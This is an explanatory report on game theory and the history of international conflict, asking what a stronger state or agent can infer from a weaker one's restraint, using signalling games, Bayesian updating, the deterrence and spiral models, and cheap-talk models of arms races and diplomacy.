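# How a stronger agent should read a weaker agent's restraint

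## What is restraint, and why can the same act mean opposite things?

In the study of conflict, restraint means not taking a hostile or self-serving action that an observer thinks an agent might have taken. This report considers cases where a stronger agent, the party more likely to win an open fight, watches a weaker agent that does not attack, resist or make demands. The stronger agent must decide whether to take what it likes, strike first, inspect, bargain or trust. Game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and a long literature on war and diplomacy both offer predictions about that decision.

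The United States faced such a decision in the early 2000s. China was the weaker of the two, its economy was growing fast, and it had made no serious attempt to overturn the US-led international order. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains why some observers would not take this as a sign that China was content. By cooperating, China avoided containment and kept its economy growing, so it would have cooperated whether it was content with the order or planned to overturn it later. The United States hedged by competing with China without going to war to stop its rise.

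### Six explanations for one behaviour

At least six explanations can fit a case like this, and they call for different responses.

| Why the weaker agent holds back | What would change its behaviour | What the stronger agent should do, if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill: it does not want what an attack would win | Little, unless someone threatens it | Cooperate and leave it alone |
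| Inability: it would act but lacks the means | Getting the means | Relax for now, and watch what it acquires |
| Fear of retaliation: it could act but expects punishment | The threat of punishment lapsing | Keep the threat believable |
| Waiting: it expects better odds later | The balance of power moving its way | Settle or contain it while the advantage lasts |
| Concealment: it is hiding its strength or its preparations | Being ready | Inspect before assuming that it is weak |
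| Pressure from third parties: an ally or patron restrains it | The ally leaving or changing its mind | Deal with the ally as well |

The motives in the table can overlap or be hard to tell apart. A weaker agent can be afraid and waiting at the same time, and fear is easy to mistake for weakness. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives the case of Hungary, where the West held back from confronting the Soviet Union. Western governments thought the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to fight, that Hungary was not worth the risk, even though they did not think it was stronger than they were or that a war would hurt them more. An observer who inferred from their inaction that they could not fight would have been wrong.

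Third-party pressure is also conditional. Yoder notes that allies may punish a state for breaking a promise to cooperate with someone else, but only if the state has allies whose punishment would matter and who could credibly threaten to leave. A stronger agent that relies on a patron to restrain the weaker agent needs to check whether the patron has that leverage.

Looking harder at the behaviour will not always help. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) compares the problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A nearby golf ball, a more distant baseball and an even more distant basketball can all produce the same pattern on the retina, and without other clues the viewer cannot tell which it is. He argues that such cases are rare in vision but frequent in international politics.

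His example from war is the German attack on Norway. The British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway, but they expected the Germans to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for a breakout and an invasion, so each new sighting seemed to confirm a breakout but fit an invasion equally well. An observer needs a point where the two routes diverge, and restraint often comes before any such point.

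Concealment is a further problem because someone has to be looking for the right clue to detect it. Before the Cuban missile crisis, several ships with unusually large hatches sailed for Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. Strategic missiles were about the only cargo that fit that description. Jervis thinks that only someone already trying to prove that the Soviet Union would run great risks was likely to notice.

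Observers can also miss restraint or misread its cause. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, points out that cooperative acts are undramatic and can pass as "nonevents". For example, American statesmen made little of the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War. Restraint is even easier to miss, because nothing happens. When observers do notice good behaviour, they tend to believe that their own actions produced it, as Jervis had proposed in the 1968 article. A stronger agent with this habit will credit its threats for the weaker agent's restraint and overlook the possibility that the weaker agent never meant any harm.

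Jervis thinks governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he adds that correcting this bias might not serve them. Trusting an enemy may do so much more harm than suspecting a friend that a government is better off erring towards suspicion.

### Two questions behind the six explanations

The stronger agent needs to know whether the weaker agent wishes it harm, because that determines the risk of leaving the weaker agent alone. It also needs to know whether the weaker agent could hurt it if pressed, which determines the risk of pushing.

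A weaker agent that is benign, meaning that it would not harm the other side even if it safely could, may still be dangerous to push. For example, a small country with no ambitions abroad and a well-armed population can hurt a stronger agent, but only if the stronger agent starts a conflict. A hostile agent with no means to do harm is safe to push today but perhaps dangerous to ignore for ten years. If the weaker agent is hostile and armed, deterrence and bargaining make sense. If it is benign and helpless, the stronger agent has nothing to fear whether or not it pushes, but the weaker agent is in danger because exploitation (taking something in the expectation of little resistance) seems to carry no risk.

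The second question covers willingness to fight as well as weapons. Political scientists call this willingness resolve, meaning how much loss an agent will accept in a fight rather than give way. Jervis's 1988 article shows why counting weapons is not enough. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan went ahead because its military position was deteriorating and it saw a chance to gain influence over its neighbours. A state can rationally fight at poor odds if losing would not be much worse than the concessions needed to avoid war.

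Jervis also says that the most dangerous pair of errors is to underestimate an adversary's strength while exaggerating its hostility, which makes war especially likely. Restraint encourages both errors, because quiet behaviour does nothing to contradict the thought that "they hate us but they dare not move".

### The vocabulary of signalling games

Game theorists study such problems with signalling games, in which one player knows something about itself that the other does not. They call this private knowledge the player's type. Here, a neighbour's type is whether it would raid if it could do so safely.

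A signal is any action that the other player can see and might learn from, such as pulling troops back from a border. Cheap talk is a message that takes no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Jervis recounts that the United States asked Stalin directly, shortly after the Second World War, what he wanted. Any answer would be cheap talk, because a hostile leader can give the same soothing reply as a benign one. A costly signal is an action that one type of player would have to sacrifice too much to copy. Disbanding an army might qualify, if only a state with no plans for conquest would be willing to do it.

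In an invented example, a small clan lives beside a large kingdom, which thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the clan is benign. A hostile clan would gain 2 from a raid, and a benign one would gain nothing. If the kingdom attacks, the clan loses 5 and the kingdom loses 1. If the kingdom leaves the clan in place, it will eventually lose 4 if the clan is hostile and nothing if the clan is benign.

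Suppose the kingdom attacks after any raid and otherwise stays at home. A hostile clan gets 2 − 5 = −3 if it raids and 0 if it keeps quiet, so it keeps quiet, as does a benign clan. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike and the kingdom learns nothing. After a quiet year, the kingdom still puts the chance of goodwill at nine in ten. It leaves the clan alone because the expected loss from not attacking, one-tenth of 4, is less than the loss from attacking.

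If the kingdom can no longer retaliate, a hostile clan raids and keeps its 2, while a benign clan still has no reason to raid. This is a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently and so reveal themselves, and a quiet year now does show goodwill. The clan's restraint looks the same in both versions, which differ only in whether a hostile clan could have raided without being punished.

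Game theorists look here for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply given its beliefs, and players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) wherever the rule applies. In the pooling version nobody ever raids, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the kingdom should believe after a raid. The theorist has to supply that belief, and the peace depends on it. If the kingdom would take any raider to be hostile, it would attack after a raid, and the fear of that keeps the border quiet. If it thought a raider more than three-quarters likely to be benign, it would let the raid pass, and a hostile clan would then start raiding.

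The same gap can keep a bad outcome going. Suppose a receiver believes that enemies are more likely than friends to send gifts. It refuses every gift, so nobody sends one, and it never gets the experience that would correct its belief. This can happen even if nearly all the possible senders are friends. The next section uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much a quiet year should change the kingdom's beliefs when some hostile clans raid and others do not.

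### Opposite reasons to mislead

The clan and the kingdom were unsure about only one thing. In real disputes, the weaker agent may have reason to look either friendlier or fiercer than it is, and the stronger agent has to work out which.

Yoder calls the first situation reassurance. The sender tries to convince the receiver that their goals are compatible, so that the receiver will not act against the sender. A hostile sender therefore understates its hostility. In coercive bargaining, the two sides already know they want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and each tries to get a larger share by appearing willing to fight for it. A sender that cares little therefore overstates its resolve. It may also pretend to want more than it does, so that the other side gives up the part the sender actually wants.

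Restraint means different things in the two settings. Suppose a weaker state doesn't claim an island that it might be expected to want. If the stronger state thinks its neighbour is trying to reassure it, the silence is mildly good news at best, since a hostile neighbour would keep quiet too. If the stronger state thinks the two are bargaining, the silence looks like indifference, because a neighbour that cared about the island had good reason to claim it, and the stronger state may then take it. A weaker agent that keeps quiet to seem friendly can therefore persuade the stronger one that it will not fight.

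Which setting applies depends partly on what the stronger agent can do. In Yoder's account, a sender (here, the weaker agent) has reason to reassure a receiver (the stronger one) only if the receiver is unsure of the sender's goals, those goals are not so far from the receiver's that the sender would rather grab what it wants at once, and the receiver can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender. If the stronger agent can't do this, the weaker one gains nothing by reassuring it and should bluster instead. The second condition gives restraint a little meaning even when hostile types imitate benign ones, because the greediest types tend not to show restraint.

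Showing resolve and reassuring can also occur together. Yoder recounts Schelling's observation that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" implies a promise not to shoot if the other person stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. States can also bargain over one issue while reassuring on another, as China and the United States did when they disputed Taiwan and Americans remained unsure what China intended for the world economy. Yoder argues more broadly that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve, largely because friendly signals tend to require sacrifices even from states that mean them.

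### The deterrence model and the spiral model

The stronger agent also has to consider how its response will affect the weaker one. Jervis set out the two classic answers in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, compares them.

In the deterrence model, threats are safer than concessions. If one side gives something up in the hope of better behaviour, the other concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands backed by new threats. When the first side finally decides to stand firm, the other does not believe the warning, goes too far and sets off a war.

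In the spiral model, one side punishes the other in the hope of better behaviour, but the punished side becomes frightened or angry and more willing to use force. The first side decides that it was too mild and presses harder. Two parties with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so on this view conciliation is safer.

The Korean War looks like a spiral. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene in self-defence, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, Jervis writes, American leaders still believed that it had had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. A government that reasons this way will rarely discover that it frightened another country into fighting.

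Jervis says that people who argue over the models mostly disagree about the intentions of the particular state in front of them, rather than about how states behave in general. Those intentions are also the subject of the first of the stronger agent's two questions. According to the MIT handout, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, since such a state is only probing to see whether anyone has noticed. The handout also says that strong states are more likely than weak ones to attribute a concession to their own threats. This is a problem for a weaker agent that gives way out of goodwill, because the stronger agent it most needs to convince is also the one most inclined to think that it yielded out of fear.

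Contempt can start a spiral too. Separate course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a state that bullies its neighbours because it thinks they are cowards who will not respond. According to the notes, this spiral should run slowly or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the first firm response disproves its assumption. But by then the weaker agent has had to fight to correct that assumption.

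A fight doesn't show which model was right, either. Conflict between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s. The United States imposed an oil embargo in 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later. The sequence looks like a spiral, but Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed a conflict that was already there, since Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its dominance of China. When a quiet party turns violent under pressure, the stronger agent may have created the hostility or only exposed it, and the violence looks much the same in both cases.

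## How much does restraint reveal when power is unequal?

The kingdom learns less from a clan's quiet year when more of the hostile clans hold back. Suppose the kingdom borders 100 clans, 50 benign and 50 hostile, and benign clans never raid. If only 10 of the hostile clans hold back, 60 clans are quiet, and each has a 50 in 60 chance of being benign, or 0.83. If 45 hold back, 95 clans are quiet, and the chance is 50 in 95, or 0.53, which is barely higher than the 0.5 the kingdom started with.

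### The basic formula

Let b be the probability that the other side is benign, as the observer judges it beforehand, and let r be the probability that a hostile agent holds back. Benign agents always hold back. An observer who sees restraint is looking either at a benign agent, which had probability b, or at a hostile agent that held back, which had probability (1 − b)r. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the benign case by the total:

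chance of benign after restraint = b / (b + (1 − b)r)

For the clans above, b is 0.5, and r is first 0.2 and then 0.9. If r is 0, every hostile agent acts, so restraint proves goodwill. If r is 1, the formula returns b, and the observer has learned nothing. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Slantchev (2017) applies the same rule to the opposite case, in which a challenger escalates a dispute. The defender starts by giving the challenger a 50% chance of being tough. It thinks that tough challengers always escalate and weak ones escalate a third of the time, so after an escalation it should raise that chance to 75%.

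Anything that makes a hostile act more dangerous for the weaker agent pushes r towards 1. The more reliably the stronger agent deters hostile acts, the less it can learn from their absence about the weaker agent's goals.

This can be bad for both sides. Suppose the kingdom faces the same losses as in the earlier example (1 for attacking, 4 for leaving a hostile clan in place) but is more suspicious, and puts the chance that the clan is benign at only 0.7. It would attack, because the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If half of all hostile clans would have raided, a quiet year raises the chance that the clan is benign to 0.82 and lowers the expected loss from waiting to about 0.7, so the kingdom stays at home. But if its army deters nine in ten hostile clans from raiding, a quiet year raises the chance only to 0.72. The expected loss from waiting is still 1.11, so the kingdom attacks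 a clan that is probably benign.

A longer record of peace may reveal little more about a clan's goodwill. Again with b = 0.5 and r = 0.9, if a hostile clan has an independent one in ten chance of raiding each year, ten quiet years raise the chance of goodwill to 0.74. But if instead one hostile clan in ten is reckless and raids at once, while the other nine never raid as long as the kingdom is strong, the first quiet year rules out the reckless clans and raises the chance to 0.53. The next nine years add no evidence, so it stays there.

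The stronger agent also has to estimate r by guessing what hostile agents would have done. Jervis argues that governments tend to credit themselves for other countries' good behaviour, which suggests that the stronger agent will set r too high and so give the weaker agent too little credit for goodwill.

Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither the behaviour of states nor their domestic character is a reliable guide to their intentions. For this to be true, r in the formula would have to be close to 1 for nearly everything that a great power refrains from doing. That is believable for an attack on a well-armed rival, but less so for small hostile acts that the state could have got away with.

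### Looking friendlier and weaker at once

A weaker agent's restraint can change the stronger agent's estimates of both its goals and its ability to fight, and the two changes can support opposite policies.

In an invented example, a weaker agent is either benign or hostile and either can or can't fight back, and the stronger agent thinks the four combinations equally likely. Only a hostile agent able to fight back ever attacks, and it does so with probability 0.8. The stronger agent watches for a year and sees no attack.

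The three types that never attack each keep their probability of 0.25. The hostile and able type holds back only one time in five, which leaves it with 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The four values add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives the new beliefs. The last column repeats the calculation for a stronger agent that deters every attack.

| Type of weaker agent | Before | After restraint, if the hostile and able type attacks with probability 0.8 | After restraint, if it never attacks |
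|---|---|---|---|
| Benign and able | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Benign and unable | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Hostile and able | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Hostile and unable | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| All benign types | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| All able types | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Suppose the stronger agent loses 1 by launching a preventive attack but avoids a later loss of 5 if the weaker agent is hostile and able. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance that the weaker agent is hostile and able is above 0.2. That chance fell from 0.25 to 0.0625 over the quiet year, so the stronger agent no longer has a reason to strike first.

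The quiet year that removed the stronger agent's reason for a preventive attack also gave it a reason to exploit the weaker agent. Suppose exploitation gains the stronger agent 1 if the weaker one can't fight back and loses it 1.2 if the weaker one can. If p is the chance that the weaker agent can fight back, the average result is (1 − p) − 1.2p, which is positive when p is below 1/2.2, or about 0.4545. Before the quiet year p was 0.5, so exploitation would have lost 0.1 on average. Afterwards p is 0.375, so exploitation gains 0.175 on average.

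Restraint lowers the estimate of ability because only able agents attack. If hostile agents attacked equally often whether or not they could fight well, restraint would raise the chance of goodwill to 0.83 and leave the chance of ability at 0.5. States do sometimes attack at poor odds, as Japan did in 1904, so a stronger agent that takes restraint as proof of weakness assumes that the weaker agent calculates its odds carefully.

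In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Rosato describes a similar problem with disarmament. Large cuts in weapons could in principle show peaceful aims, but he thinks great powers are unlikely to make such cuts, partly because doing so might leave them vulnerable and signal a lack of resolve.

With full deterrence, the weaker agent's restraint doesn't change the stronger agent's beliefs. Exploitation still loses 0.1 on average, so the weaker agent is safe from exploitation. But the chance that it is hostile and able is still 0.25, and a stronger agent that expects its deterrent to fail one day has as much reason to strike first as it had before seeing the restraint.

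In this example, restraint protects the weaker agent from both preventive attack and exploitation only if agents that are both hostile and able to attack do so more than a quarter but less than a third of the time. If they attack less often than that, restraint doesn't lower the stronger agent's estimate of danger enough to rule out a preventive attack. If they attack more often, restraint makes the weaker agent look too feeble to resist exploitation. Other payoffs would widen this narrow range or eliminate it.

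### When the weaker agent foresees the inference

The figure of 0.8 was an arbitrary assumption. Real agents choose how to act partly by considering what the stronger agent will conclude, so fixed probabilities are only a first step. We can use them to work out how an observer should update its beliefs if it already knows how each type behaves, but not why each type would go on behaving that way.

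Slantchev's lecture works through an example in which a challenger may escalate a dispute or leave things alone. If it leaves things alone, both sides get 0. If it escalates and the defender gives in, the challenger gains 10 and the defender loses 10. If the defender resists, a weak challenger backs down, losing 10 while the defender gains 10. A tough challenger fights instead, and it loses 1 while the defender loses 15. The defender should therefore resist if it thinks the chance that the challenger is tough is below 0.8, and give in if it thinks the chance is higher.

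Assume the challenger is equally likely to be tough or weak. If weak challengers never escalated, the defender would take every escalation seriously and give in, so a weak challenger would gain by bluffing. If they always escalated, the defender would learn nothing from escalation and would resist, so bluffing would be a mistake. In equilibrium, tough challengers always escalate and weak ones bluff a quarter of the time. An escalating challenger is then tough with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8, so the defender does equally well by resisting or giving in. It resists half the time, which makes weak challengers indifferent between bluffing and staying quiet.

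In this equilibrium, every tough challenger escalates, so the defender can be certain that a quiet one is weak. The game has no benign types, who might stay quiet out of goodwill. Adding them would make silence ambiguous again, but tough challengers would still be under pressure to act visibly.

Similar pressure would change behavior in the four-type example. A hostile and able agent that expects exploitation after a quiet year has less reason to stay quiet. If all such agents attack, the chance that a quiet agent is able drops from 0.375 to 0.33, and exploitation looks safer still. Benign and able agents do not want to attack, but they may display their weapons, which also makes the remaining quiet agents look weaker. If half of them do so, while hostile and able agents still attack with probability 0.8, the chance that an agent doing neither is able falls to 0.26.

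A hostile agent that expects to be stronger later, by contrast, gains by imitating benign agents until then. If every hostile agent does this, r rises to 1 and the stronger agent can learn nothing about the weaker agent's goals from its restraint. A stronger agent that estimated r from past behaviour would be using a number that the weaker agent had a strong incentive to change.

### What both sides already knew

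Both sides also enter the dispute knowing public facts about each other, such as the size of their armies. This knowledge affects who challenges whom, even before either side can interpret the other's challenge or silence.

The political scientist James Fearon built this into a model of crises in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994). A challenger first decides whether to make a threat, and the defender decides whether to answer with a show of force. The challenger then acts on its threat or backs down, and if it acts, the defender fights or gives way. Each side knows what a war would be worth to itself but can only guess what it would be worth to the other. A leader who makes a show of force and then retreats suffers politically at home.

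A challenger that expects the defender to fight will make a threat only if it is willing to run a serious risk of war. If it expects the defender to give way, it may make a threat over something it cares much less about. The challengers that appear in a crisis have therefore selected themselves according to what they already believed about the defender, so they are not a random sample of all possible challengers. Fearon calls this a selection effect.

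*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) compares two crises. In 1914 Austria's leaders sent Serbia an ultimatum that they expected it to reject. Serbia mobilised almost at once, which was good evidence that it would fight, but this was very unlikely to stop the Austrians because they had already taken Serbian resistance into account. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela. Its diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and thought American resistance highly unlikely. When the United States gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany agreed to arbitration, even though the fleet was weaker evidence of a will to fight than Serbia's mobilisation had been.

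Fearon tested the argument on 58 crises since 1885, collected by the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. In each crisis, a challenger threatened a state and a defender made a counter-threat on that state's behalf. When the challenger was a minor power and the defender a major one, the counter-threat worked in 18 of 20 cases. It worked in only 16 of the other 38 (the article misprints this total as 34).

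Fearon finds it implausible that minor powers withdrew because they saw that they were outmatched. They would have had to overlook the major power's superior forces when they made the threat and notice them only when the major power replied.

He thinks instead that the challengers knew they were weaker and picked issues over which the stronger state might not fight. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, shortly after Kuwait had negotiated its independence from Britain. Libya threatened to intervene again in Chad in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and had let an earlier Libyan advance go unopposed. In such cases, the challenger had never doubted the defender's strength, but it learned something new about the defender's resolve from a firm reply.

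The pattern for nuclear weapons is similar. After 1945, counter-threats worked in 12 of 15 cases when the defender had nuclear weapons and in 2 of 9 when it did not. Fearon sees at most two cases in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger to back off. He thinks the success rates differ because challengers tended to test nuclear powers on distant and minor interests. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others.

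The evidence for this account is only suggestive. The account predicts that a public sign of commitment, such as an alliance, should discourage most challenges, but that when a challenge does come, the defender's counter-threat should fail more often, because only determined challengers remain. Alliances and geographical closeness fit the prediction. Trade does not. Defenders with strong trade ties were more likely to fight, but their counter-threats did not fail more often. If this is not an accident, Fearon says, challengers were ignoring useful public information.

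Researchers have also disagreed about which crises to count. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined Huth and Russett's cases and found at most two successful deterrent threats where Huth and Russett had counted 34. Lebow and Stein had dropped many crises in which one side's threat did not look serious. Fearon argues in the 2002 article that the selection effect would produce this result, because removing half-hearted challenges leaves the challengers that were hardest to stop. But his argument depends on what leaders believed before each crisis, which historians have to reconstruct from incomplete records.

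Later statistical work gives the argument mixed support. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) presents another model, which treats a crisis as a contest of endurance in which backing down becomes more politically damaging over time. Partell and Palmer, in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, tested that model on data about militarised disputes and found strong support overall. They also found that relative national capabilities tended to affect how crises ended, so challengers had probably not fully allowed for the known imbalance beforehand.

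Signorino and Tarar (2006) show that the chance of war need not rise or fall steadily with the factors that affect deterrence, although the standard regressions in earlier studies assume that it does. Fearon's regressions make this assumption too, but his simple counts of cases don't depend on it.

*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that scholars may become quite good at anticipating crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which ones turn into wars. We would expect this if states had already used the public facts to decide whether to enter a crisis, so that the outcome depended mostly on what each side still kept private.

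The same reasoning applies to a weaker agent that makes no challenge. Everyone already knows which agent is stronger, so restraint adds no information about that. The stronger agent can learn from it only about things that were private, such as the weaker agent's goals, its resolve or forces it has kept hidden. Even then, restraint is informative only if some types of weaker agent would have acted differently.

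A stronger agent should therefore give more weight to restraint on issues where the weaker side had some hope of success. Suppose a weaker state leaves two of its neighbour's provinces alone, as a friendly state always would. One contains the neighbour's capital, which nine in ten hostile states would also leave alone. The other is a remote island that the neighbour might not defend, and only four in ten hostile states would leave it alone. If the neighbour starts out thinking the weaker state is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, restraint over the capital raises its estimate of goodwill to 0.53, while restraint over the island raises it to 0.71.

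But if only states able to fight would have tried to take the island, leaving it alone is also better evidence of weakness. In the four-type example, the probability that a quiet agent is able falls to 0.375 when agents that are both hostile and able attack with probability 0.8, but only to 0.49 when they attack with probability 0.1.

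## Can the weaker agent say convincingly why it holds back?

A weaker agent that worries about looking feeble can't convince the stronger one just by saying that it is peaceful by choice but would defend itself if attacked, because every type of weaker agent would like the stronger one to believe this. A hostile clan wants the kingdom to think it is friendly, and a clan without weapons wants the kingdom to think it is armed. If the kingdom believed the statement, every clan would make it, so the kingdom learns nothing from hearing it.

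Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. The receiver ignores what the sender says, so the sender has no reason to tell the truth, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring it. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, and some have no better one. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling. The lecture also covers senders who want the same thing whatever their type, such as clans that all want the kingdom to leave them alone. In equilibrium, such a sender must be indifferent among the messages it sends, because if one message made an attack less likely, every clan would choose it.

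### How much a biased sender can say

Most neighbours' interests are partly shared and partly opposed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something the receiver does not. The sender transmits a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose a stronger state must decide how much of a disputed valley to leave to its weaker neighbour. The neighbour's strength, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the neighbour knows it. The stronger state wants to leave exactly the share t, because leaving less would provoke resistance and leaving more would give up land it could have kept. The neighbour wants slightly more, t + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual share and the share it wants.

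The weaker state can't credibly report its exact strength here. If b is 0.05 and the stronger state believes exact figures, a state with a strength of 0.4 will claim 0.45, and states with other strengths will exaggerate too. Vaguer reports can still be credible. Suppose the weaker state says only "weak", "middling" or "strong", each word covers an interval of strengths, and the stronger state responds as if the weaker state's strength were the midpoint of that interval. A weak state that calls itself middling then risks getting much more than it wants, which in this model is as bad for it as getting much less.

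A state on the boundary between two intervals must like both responses equally, so the share it wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length a, then N intervals have a total length of Na + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since a has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the weaker state can use at most three. The intervals are divided at 0.133 and 0.467, and the stronger state responds with shares of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A weaker state with a strength of 0.133 wants a share of 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.3. Knowing which interval contains the weaker state's strength reduces the stronger state's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016.

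The intervals get wider towards the top because the weaker state wants to exaggerate its strength. An admission of weakness is therefore fairly precise, while "strong" covers more than half of the range. At a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible, so the weaker state can't convey anything.

Crawford and Sobel show that equilibrium messages take this interval form under much more general assumptions, and that these messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof.

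The valley example has only one unknown quantity. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, writing about lobbyists and stock analysts, note that cheap talk about a single quantity works only if the incentive to exaggerate is not too large. A weaker agent has at least two things to report, its goals and its ability to fight. A statement such as "we are friendlier than you think, but also weaker" may be easier to believe than a claim to be both friendlier and stronger, because it admits a weakness.

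### How talk can prevent an arms race

In Sobel and Crawford's model only the receiver acts, but in many standoffs both sides act, and each would hold back if it were sure the other would. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) models two countries that decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that builds pays c, an amount only it knows, and gains a small amount g if the other doesn't build. A country that doesn't build while the other does loses d, which is more than building could ever cost.

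Most countries in this model like mutual restraint best, but would rather build weapons than stay unarmed beside an armed neighbour. Only a country whose cost of building is below g will build regardless of what the other does.

In an invented example, costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, g is 0.01 and d is 1.5. Only 1% of countries want to build regardless, but the 1% risk of facing one of them makes every country with a cost below about 0.025 build as a precaution. Now 2.5% of countries build, so those with costs up to 0.047 build too. After nine such rounds everyone builds, even though 99% of countries would have been content if neither side had built.

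Suppose the two countries can talk first. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a simple sorting, in which aggressive countries say "Hawk" and peaceful ones say "Dove", always ends in an arms race. An aggressive country would rather claim to be peaceful, because admitting its aggression gives its neighbour a reason to arm.

They find a stranger arrangement that does work. "Very tough" countries, which have the lowest costs of building, and "normal" countries, which have the highest, say Dove. Only the "fairly tough" countries in between say Hawk. If both countries say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, very tough countries build and normal ones don't.

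In the example, very tough countries have costs below 0.102 and normal countries have costs above 0.182. The table gives the average result of each plan for one country of each kind.

| Cost of building | Say Hawk, and build unless the other also says Hawk | Say Dove, then build | Say Dove, and build only if the other says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (very tough) | −0.046 | −0.042 | −0.157 |
| 0.14 (fairly tough) | −0.129 | −0.132 | −0.164 |
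| 0.50 (normal) | −0.460 | −0.492 | −0.193 |

Each country does best by following its part in the arrangement, though the fairly tough one only narrowly. Saying Hawk makes the other side more likely to build, but it removes all doubt about what the other side will do. A fairly tough country values that certainty most, because it wants neither to build needlessly nor to gamble on its neighbour's restraint.

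After both sides say Dove, each puts the chance that the other is very tough at 0.102/0.920, or 11%. Any normal country would then lose 0.166 on average by staying unarmed and at least 0.173 by building, even after allowing for the possible gain. The spiral stops because the fairly tough countries, which would have built in response to an 11% risk and so alarmed the next group, have nearly all said Hawk.

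Both countries now stay unarmed about 68% of the time, whereas without talk they never do. If g falls to 0.0001, the figure rises to about 96%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100% as g approaches zero. But the countries could still end up babbling, or in another equilibrium where they stay at peace only about half the time.

Trust remains risky because in about 17% of cases a very tough country says Dove and then builds while a normal neighbour stays unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström show that no cheap talk can eliminate this problem, because a country determined to build never wants to warn the other side. Their historical example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Hitler was signing treaties he didn't intend to keep, and the British, who knew his real military strength was hard to judge, thought trusting him was worth the risk.

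In this model, the most and the least dangerous countries send the same reassuring message, so a stronger agent that hears it from a quiet neighbour should not assume that the neighbour is harmless. The message is worth trusting only if the most dangerous countries are rare.

### Why an irresolute state may not dare to threaten

A message can also carry information because the other side may react badly to it. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality and didn't want to see Austria permanently weakened. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, asks why Russia believed this, given that the reply required no sacrifice from Germany, no domestic audience heard it, and its wording was too vague to put much of Germany's reputation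 at stake.

Trager answers that the reply was dangerous to give. Both governments understood that even a hint of a threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main rival. A German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. According to a Russian diplomat Trager quotes, Russia dropped the idea of declaring war on Austria because Bismarck, the German chancellor, had given warning.

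In Trager's model, a sender wants to stop a target from taking something. The sender first threatens or stays quiet. The target then gives way or takes what it wants, and can also prepare for war by arming, mobilising or finding allies. Finally, either side can attack. Trager proves that if preparation makes no difference to a war, threats don't influence the target. Threatening would then carry no risk, so irresolute senders would threaten as readily as resolute ones.

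In his numerical example, the sender gets 0.6 if the target gives way and 0.4 if the target takes what it wants without a war. Winning a war is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0, before subtracting the cost of fighting. The sender has a 50% chance of winning against an unprepared target and 30% against a prepared one. If the sender threatens, 66% of targets give way and the other 34% prepare and attack. If the sender stays quiet, every target takes what it wants.

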